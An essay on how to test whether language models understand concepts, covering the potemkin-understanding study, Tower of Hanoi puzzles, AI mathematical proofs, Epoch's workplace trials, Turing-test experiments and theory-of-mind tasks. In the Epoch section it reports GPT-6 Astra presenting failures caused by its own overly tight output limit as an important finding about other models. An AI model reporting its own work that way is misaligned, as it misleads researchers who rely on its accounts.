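Companies keep the parameters of most leading models private, so outsiders usually have to judge these models by their behaviour. A teacher who suspects that a student has only memorised a definition asks the student to apply it. Researchers have tested LLMs in the same way and found failures at tasks as simple as writing a rhyme, though LLMs have since helped to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

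### What makes a test informative

A correct answer is weak evidence of understanding if the system could easily have got it some other way. For example, an LLM could give the right answer to the Monty Hall problem from memory, because many books and web pages explain it. In this problem, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets you switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three, because it wins whenever your first choice was wrong.

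A tester can make the Monty Hall problem harder to answer from memory by changing the numbers. With five doors and a host who opens three of them to reveal goats, switching wins four times out of five. The tester can also replace the doors with envelopes and the car with a cheque. This should not change the answer, so a system that answers differently was relying on the wording.

The most revealing question changes the detail that the answer depends on. Suppose the host has forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random and reveals a goat. The chance that your door has the car and he reveals a goat is 1/3, since both other doors then hide goats. The chance that the car is behind one of the other doors and he reveals a goat is 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3. The two cases are equally likely, so switching no longer helps, and someone who has only memorised "always switch"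 will get this wrong.

New cases matter especially for LLMs, because published tests often end up in their training data. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers wrote new tests of reasoning about other minds because the old ones were probably in GPT-4's training data. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had a similar problem with Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic level. But models have a lot of information about this game, so the researchers also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest level, Astra won 35% of games in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest level is easier than the original's, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but memory of the old game can't fully explain success at the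 new one.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

People trust exams even though they contain only a tiny fraction of the possible questions on a subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute this trust to the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand things. A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose everyone who misunderstands haiku thinks either that the middle line has eight syllables or that syllables don't matter. Asking whether a single 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would then catch all of them, because only someone who understands haiku would say no.

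Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions like this a keystone. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible use of it valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of cases such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those cases agrees with it on all others. But an LLM might reject the 5-8-5 poem and accept a 5-7-6 one, which no person in the example would do. It would then have "potemkin understanding", named after villages that were supposedly just facades. Exams designed for people are therefore reliable for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do.

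To find out whether they do, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, or in 211 of 224 cases. They then had to use the same concepts in three ways:

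- decide whether an example was a genuine instance of the concept
- write an example that met certain conditions
- edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to produce the rhymes when asked to use it. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

The potemkin rate is the share of such tasks a model gets wrong, counting only the concepts it has defined correctly. Suppose, with invented counts, that a model defines 30 of 32 concepts correctly, then gets 66 of 300 yes-or-no questions about those 30 wrong, or 22%. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so the researchers double the figure to 0.44, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. If the model also writes 30 examples and 12 are wrong, the rate for that task is 12/30, or 0.40. The researchers don't double this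 rate, because guessing would hardly ever produce a valid haiku.

The scaling makes the published results easy to misread. In the table, the share of wrong classifications is half the published rate.

| Model | Classifying: published rate | Classifying: share wrong | Writing: share wrong | Editing: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
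| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, not more than half. That is still a high error rate for models that had just defined the concepts. In the writing task, small differences between models mean little because each model wrote only one example per concept.

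### Do the models contradict themselves?

These errors could come from a consistent misconception or from conflicting versions of the same concept. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately whether what they had written was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases (the published score, 0.22, is also double the actual rate). The researchers conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent as well as mistaken.

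The conclusion fits some models much better than others. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 2%, even though 39% of its examples in the writing task were wrong. Its mistakes look more like stable misconceptions, or trouble with the extra conditions in that task.

Another test used questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For each question a model got right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. The grade differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. They again doubled this rate, to 0.62, and call the result a lower bound because a model may also mark its own mistakes as correct.

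In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, Claude correctly identifies second cousins and then makes up a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, since they are great-grandchildren of two brothers, but rejects the answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as misunderstanding because a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. But the rejection could equally be a slip in counting generations, which people also make.

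### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Many teachers would disagree, since students often recite definitions they can't apply. They accept that one might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This is the study's best evidence that the gap doesn't come only from trusting definitions too much.

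It is less clear how people would have done on the same tasks. The researchers answered the objection that the tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make. Testing people would have been more convincing, because many tasks required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write a paradox about gratitude that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to fill in a three-by-three table with payoffs that were all different, so that exactly four outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on that task.

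Some of the errors may also have had other causes. Haiku, slant rhymes and metre depend on the sound of words, but models receive text as tokens, which can cut across syllables. For the psychological biases, models had to judge posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer, so a model could be marked wrong even when one of the psychologists agreed with it.

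The definition of potemkin understanding is also very strict, because a single misinterpreted case counts against a system. People who understand the sunk cost fallacy still misjudge some examples. If understanding comes in degrees, a model that classifies about three-quarters of examples correctly has some understanding of the concepts, though less than the definitions it gives suggest.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about models from late 2026. The argument about exams does not depend on the rates, because even for a model that makes far fewer mistakes, a test is informative only if we know how systems of that kind fail.

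### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning, using puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of discs. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the procedure hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could not reason in a general way.

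Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the test measured things other than reasoning. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15, so the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. Some of the other puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test counted failure to solve it as a failure of reasoning. Lawsen also found that models could write a correct program to solve the 15-disc tower, though this is weak evidence of understanding because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses.

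We would also expect a sudden collapse from occasional slips. If a model knows the procedure but gets one move in a thousand wrong, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves. That is 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. A person working in their head would do much worse, and we wouldn't conclude that they had forgotten the procedure.

The replies don't explain all the results. One model solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, even though they had room for more. A better test of whether a model understands the procedure would be to show it a position from the middle of a long solution and ask for the next move. The model could then show that it knows what to do without having to make a thousand moves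 correctly.

### Proofs of open problems

Since then, AI systems have solved problems far harder than these. According to AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's Astra solved ten other major open problems a few weeks later. The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. By his own account, Alpöge started the search in an easier mathematical setting, then steered it towards one where he thought he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

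The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. There is no version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero concludes that we now know that the hypothesis is true but not why.

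Other AI proofs are easier to follow. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

On an ability-based account, these proofs are strong evidence of understanding. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one, and finding proofs is a large part of what we expect from someone who understands a field. We also expect mathematicians to explain their results and recognise which problems are worth working on, but a proof alone is little evidence of those abilities. The achievement belongs most clearly to Claude, Alpöge and Lean together, since Alpöge chose the direction and Lean caught the errors.

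A model-based account has to explain how Claude found the steps. A program with a proof checker could in principle try steps at random until something worked. But even with only ten options at each step, a 100-step argument could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so the search needed some way to tell promising steps from hopeless ones. Gupta and Pruthi were right that someone can check Euclid's proof without seeing why he added 1, but finding the proof requires coming up with the idea of adding 1 before there is anything to check.

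The finished proof does not show whether Claude relied on a unified picture of the subject or a large collection of rules of thumb. Its length doesn't show this either, since Lean code has to spell out details that mathematicians would skip. If nobody manages to extract a short explanation, the proof may be an example of what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which works but is too complicated to state or teach.

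The history requirement is hard to apply to mathematics, because numbers don't cause anything and so even human mathematicians have no causal contact with them. A supporter could reply that the right history is training in mathematical practice. Claude got some of that training from the texts it learned from, and models trained with automatic checkers also learn from whether their answers are correct. As for the experience requirement, a proof is no evidence that its author, human or machine, experienced anything.

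### Failing at ordinary research

Models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis still have trouble with the routine work of a small research organisation. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt, without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. They warn that 65% still means a failed task, because someone would have to find and fix the mistakes.

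Astra ran an experiment to test other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who understood the experiment would have asked what happens with a higher limit. Astra could probably have explained, if asked, that an interrupted test is weak evidence of what a model can do, so this looks like another failure to use something it could state. But people make the same mistake. A year earlier, Lawsen and other critics had accused Shojaee and colleagues of almost exactly this.

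Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch repeated the tests in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie for first on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about leading models, but its authors call their findings tentative and plan to use a larger sample.

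The models did better where the task was well defined, as in programming and data analysis. Training may explain part of the difference, because a program can check a proof and reward a model for getting it right but cannot reliably tell whether a finding is important. Picking out the key finding requires knowing what question the research was meant to answer, which is close to Popper's requirement for understanding a theory. On an ability-based account, the models therefore understand research less well than they understand the mathematics or code it contains.

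### How to weigh uneven results

AGI Friday describes Fable failing a question that Google's Gemini got right, weeks after Fable had resolved the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI's Sol got the same question right on some attempts but not others. Someone online had asked how a model that good at mathematics could recommend a café that closed two years ago, and another person's reply implied that human mathematicians make similar mistakes.

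The joke is fair, because these results are compatible. Proving a theorem and knowing which cafés are open are different targets, and a system can understand one without the other. A failure counts against understanding only of the target it concerns, and only if a lack of understanding caused it. The model may instead have failed because the café closed after the training data ended. Similarly, the syllogism circuit in the previous section handled logical form correctly even when other mechanisms overrode it, so on a model-based account a wrong answer doesn't prove that the right representation was missing.

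A result is stronger evidence of understanding the less likely it would be without understanding. To use invented numbers, suppose that 95% of people who understand a concept can define it, but only 10% of those who don't can. If you start out undecided, at 50%, a correct definition should raise your confidence to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If an LLM without understanding would still produce a correct definition 90% of the time, because it has read so many definitions, the same answer should raise your confidence only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. This is the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues, expressed in degrees of confidence. By the same reasoning, a new proof is better evidence than a definition, because a system without any understanding of the mathematics would be very unlikely to find the proof.

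The same reasoning applies to failures. If a system that understands the Tower of Hanoi would almost certainly make a slip somewhere in 32,767 moves, then failing to list them all is hardly evidence that a system doesn't understand the puzzle. Mistaking an output limit for a lack of ability is stronger evidence of poor understanding, though less so if competent researchers often make the same mistake.

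The abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that scientists have long faced this question with animals, infants and people with brain injuries, and recommends using their tests. Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at something unexpected. Someone who can't name a comb after a stroke may still use one correctly, so neurologists test naming and use separately. The speaker suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns highlight features of human thought that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

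One such feature could be that a person's abilities usually occur together. People who can explain what a rhyme is can normally hear one and think of one. If having a concept means having these abilities as a connected whole, then GPT-4o lacked the concept of an ABAB rhyme, however good its explanation. If it means having enough of them, GPT-4o had part of the concept. More tests can't decide between these definitions, but they can show how closely a model's abilities are connected. This matters in practice even to people who don't care about the definition, because the less closely a model's abilities are connected, the less we can infer from its good answers about how it will handle an unfamiliar case.

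A fair comparison also requires testing people on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. People often do worse than researchers imagine. Top Slay the Spire players did much better than Astra, winning an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest level and about 95% in the sequel. But they are experts, and a typical player might do worse than the model. Epoch's models had no human help, while a new employee can ask a colleague what a report is for, though the models had been trained on far more text than any employee will read.

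The choice of tasks can also distort the comparison. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing it is sensible for tracking progress on unsolved tasks, but the average score then leaves out something the models can already do.

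## Conversation: passing for human and understanding a person

The best-known proposal for comparing machines with people is the test that Alan Turing described in 1950. He began with a party game in which a man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator tries to work out which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and, as *Who are you?* (2026) explains, asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted, without setting a pass mark, that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

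Turing wanted the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?" The interrogator can bring up almost any subject, so Turing expected a machine to need a very wide range of abilities to keep up. If nobody could tell it from a person, he argued, we would have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. Block and Searle reject that conclusion, and both describe systems that they say would pass without intelligence or understanding.

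### ELIZA

People credited machines with understanding long before any machine could pass for human. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and used fixed rules to turn what someone typed into a reply. "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?", although the program contained no information about unhappiness. Users still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum objected when some people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test.

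The ELIZA effect is the main reason to distrust tests that rely on human judges. It also makes ELIZA a useful baseline, because we learn little about a modern system from a test on which it does no better than ELIZA.

### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator decided which one was human. The median game had only eight messages.

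The researchers gave some models minimal instructions, saying that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human. They also told other models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system over the real person as the human in 1,023 games.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
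|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the AI system half the time. With the persona, Llama 3.1 did about as well as the people it competed against, and GPT-4.5 did better. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing. Turing predicted that a machine would win at least 30% of the time, and the two newer models did so overall even without the persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

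Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and extended the games from five minutes to 15. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably tell either LLM from a person.

A model also passed in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That is too few games to rule out a moderate ability among judges to spot the machine.

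Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, judges took the best system for human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. Failing to pass for human doesn't show a failure to understand. The physicist Stephen Hawking understood what he was saying, but he might have failed the same test because he spoke through a synthesiser.

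### What the judges relied on

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the shorter games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of conversations. They made small talk, such as about jobs and daily activities, in 61%, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. The reasons they gave afterwards were most often about style, such as a typo, or about how smoothly the conversation went, and some wrote that they could "just tell".

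Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective for telling models from people. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer questions about being in love because so many people have written about it. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they picked the witness who didn't know something as the human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes like a person, not by displaying knowledge.

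ELIZA's wins also came partly from what people expect of AI. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they thought an AI would not be so rude. They may have been less gullible than the ELIZA effect suggests, since they expected an AI to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA didn't seem that way.

These results show that the win rate is a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4o can follow a conversation far better than ELIZA, yet the two had similarly low win rates. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but it is very unlikely to have doubled the model's understanding of what interrogators said. A model would also lose the game if it understood the question "Are you human?" and answered truthfully.

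Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't explain everything, because a model wins only by seeming more human than a real person answering at the same time. That is reasonable, since slang alone would not make a model seem human if its replies made no sense. They still conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, in the sense of how well someone matches the interrogator's idea of a human. The real people were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and might have done better if they had been.

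The researchers supplied the persona, and the models did much worse without it. Passing could have been better evidence of understanding if the models had worked out for themselves how to deceive the interrogator, because a model would then have to represent what the interrogator expects of people and of machines. Bergen concludes that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

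### Following what someone means

Understanding a person differs from resembling one because it requires reasoning about that person's beliefs, wishes and intentions, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. If a guest says "It's getting late", for example, the host has to work out whether the guest is remarking on the time or asking to leave. The answer depends on what the guest wants and what the guest thinks the host already knows.

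In the Strange Stories test, test-takers explain why someone said something that wasn't literally true. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave it to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, which they tested with and without written reasoning. All the models correctly explained every lie, joke, white lie, misunderstanding and case of pretending. Sarcasm and double bluffs caused a few errors. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cupboard, and a bag of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. His father comes in and says everything is so clean now. Claude with reasoning and Grok both considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't noticed the flour. That explanation fits his words, but anyone who pictures the kitchen would find it unlikely.

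### The cat in the basket

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to study children. The following version comes from the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who used it to test LLMs.

John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a box and a basket. John puts the cat in the basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, puts it in the box and goes to work. John comes back to the room, not knowing what happened while he was out. Where does he think the cat is?

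The answer is the basket. To get this right, a child has to keep John's belief separate from the truth, which most children learn to do at around ages four to six. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%. Kosinski concluded that the best models of the time performed like nine-year-olds on such tasks. He later tested GPT-4 on 40 newly written tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

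In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) slightly changed the story so that the correct answer became the box. GPT-3.5 still favoured the place where John had left the cat.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | 97% |
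| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is what Mark, who moved the cat, thinks | 99% |

In another of Ullman's stories, Sam fills a bag with popcorn, then labels it "chocolate" herself. GPT-3.5 gave an 87% probability that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually end, but not how people form beliefs in general. Ullman argued that one revealing failure can outweigh many successes, because a model may pass a test with a familiar answer by repeating what it has learned.

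The errors need not mean that the model could not represent beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories one detail at a time and found that models often missed the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent bag knows what is in it. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. In those cases the models lacked knowledge of transparent bags, which they had only read about, rather than the idea that a belief can be false.

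### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to estimate where someone would look for an object that had been moved from a blue container to a red one. Adults who know the true location tend to give it slightly too much weight, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias, and put the probability that the person would look in the blue container at about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o put it at only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. GPT-5 was therefore more accurate than people typically are, but also less humanlike in this respect.

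De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories modelled on Ullman's, and the models solved most of them, including those where one character tells another what happened. But every model failed when an object was on a container instead of in it. With transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none.

In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's reasoning summary called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think solving such stories takes a mental picture of the room. The missing inference that Pi and colleagues identified would explain the failure equally well. The wording may also have contributed, since someone who walks into a room might glance first at where they left something.

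Another error is harder to explain by missing pictures. In this story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had put the toys there. It kept its correct answers to some other stories after the same follow-up, so it had not simply learned to back down when questioned. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution, and that training in reasoning mainly improves this reliability.

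### From predicting people to dealing with them

Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. Someone who predicts that an opponent will always play rock, but keeps playing scissors, has only the literal kind. They found that prominent open models could also predict others without adapting to them, much as Mancoridis and colleagues found models that could define a rhyme scheme but not use it. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise report that what LLMs say about other people doesn't consistently predict how the LLMs then act. *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to dialogue, where a model must also forecast how a conversation will develop.

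For conversation, the functional kind matters more, because a model might correctly state that a user is a beginner and then give an explanation that only an expert could follow.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the false-belief task into a test of action. They told models which beliefs to produce in characters, instead of asking what a character believes, and let the models move characters and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once. There were 600 tasks, and 40 people each attempted 15 of them.

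GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. It did about as well when it had to produce false beliefs as when it only had to answer questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to produce them. The gap between predicting and acting is therefore not a fixed limitation of LLMs. However, GPT-5's results varied more than people's did when the setting changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding, even though the setting didn't affect the logic of the task.

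On an ability-based account, these results show that the best models of 2025 had a substantial but uneven understanding of other people's beliefs. However, the characters in the tasks believed whatever they saw and did nothing unless the model moved them, whereas a real speaker may be mistaken, evasive or unsure what they want.

### Communication without understanding

Some philosophers and sociologists think these tests measure the wrong thing. The sociologist Elena Esposito defends this view in "How Algorithms Communicate without Understanding", an article in Philosophy & Digitality's *LLMs and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (2025). Her argument, which Fenoglio (2026) sets out in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

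Luhmann described communication as a combination of three selections. One person selects a piece of information and a way of expressing it, and another understands it by distinguishing what was said from the act of saying it. Only this last step, on the receiver's side, completes the communication. The speaker's private thoughts play no part unless they show in what was said. People often picture communication as sending a thought from one mind to another, but Luhmann denied that anything is sent.

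Esposito concludes that an algorithm can take part in communication without understanding anything. Its output must be neither fully predictable nor random, so that it can surprise people and give them something to interpret. If you ask a chatbot how to end a story and its suggestion gives you a better idea, you have communicated with it, whether or not it understood the story.

This explains how a conversation with an LLM can be useful, and even illuminating, even if the LLM understands nothing. It isn't evidence that the LLM understands nothing, because Luhmann's definition leaves out the speaker's inner states whether the speaker is a person or an LLM, so it can't distinguish a speaker who understands from one who doesn't.

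Fenoglio goes further and argues that LLMs cannot understand, drawing on Wittgenstein's idea of a *language game*, a shared activity in which words have a use, such as giving orders, joking or consoling. When a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one, the word gets its meaning from what they do with it. The activity also sets standards, so an assistant who brings a brick has made a mistake. Fenoglio therefore holds that following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can correct you and ask for your reasons. On this view, a machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition.

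The philosopher Robert Brandom describes this practice as keeping score. If you tell a friend that the train leaves at six, you also commit yourself to its not leaving at seven. The friend can ask how you know, and can blame you if you were wrong. According to Fenoglio, only the human side keeps score in a conversation with an LLM. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of using it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. Fenoglio calls this *asymmetric communication*.

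Fenoglio says that neither greater capability nor a better world model would change any of this. A better world model would only give people a more elaborate product to interpret. No test could change it either, because the requirement is a position in a practice, not an ability. Holding that position is a further requirement for understanding, separate from the right abilities, internal model, history or experiences. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system one.

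### Does an LLM already take part?

One could reply that an LLM in a long conversation already does much of what Fenoglio reserves for people. Suppose you are planning a dinner with a chatbot and mention that your sister doesn't eat meat. Twenty messages later you suggest a stew, and it points out that the recipe contains bacon. You say you meant the lentil stew, so it drops the objection and adjusts the shopping list. The chatbot has kept track of what you said, held you to it, accepted a correction and worked out what followed.

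In this exchange, correctness was not only up to you. The chatbot challenged your suggestion by a standard you had set, and you answered by explaining what you meant. Fenoglio would say that you still decided whether its challenge counted. But you would also decide whether to accept the same challenge from a friend, and your friend would still be taking part in the conversation.

Wittgenstein's ideas support this reply as much as they support Fenoglio's argument. Fenoglio reads him as treating understanding as a capacity people show by taking part competently in a practice, not a private event that accompanies correct speech. If so, a machine's competent participation should be some evidence that it understands. Fenoglio cites the philosopher O'Connor, who concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether LLMs are fellow participants in language games. That seems right if participation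 includes having a recognised position, but then we need a reason to think that understanding also requires that position.

Responsibility is the best candidate for such a reason, because nothing happens to the chatbot if your sister eats bacon. A friend who made the mistake might be embarrassed and check more carefully next time, but a chatbot with no memory between conversations loses your correction when the conversation ends. Training can correct a model more lastingly, but the model doesn't choose which corrections to accept.

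People can understand something without being responsible for what they say, however. A five-year-old who says that John will look in the basket understands his mistake, although nobody would hold her to a contract. Fenoglio could answer that adults are already bringing her into the practice by correcting her and asking for her reasons, and that she will one day be fully answerable for what she says. But she already understands John's mistake, before she is fully answerable. A chatbot's lack of responsibility is a good reason not to let it answer for a promise or a diagnosis, but a weaker reason to deny that it understood what you meant about the stew.

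## Legal argument: applying rules to cases

Nearly all law is in writing, but a lawyer has to do more than remember the texts. Suppose a court once ordered a shop to pay a customer who slipped on spilled oil. A lawyer who relies on this precedent must decide whether it sets a rule about oil, any spill, or any danger the shop should have dealt with. She has to see that how long the oil had been on the floor is relevant and the customer's job is not. She must work out how the rule applies to a loose tile from its purpose, which is to make shops take reasonable care. She should also expect the shop's lawyer to argue that the tile came loose only a minute before the fall.

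### No vehicles in the park

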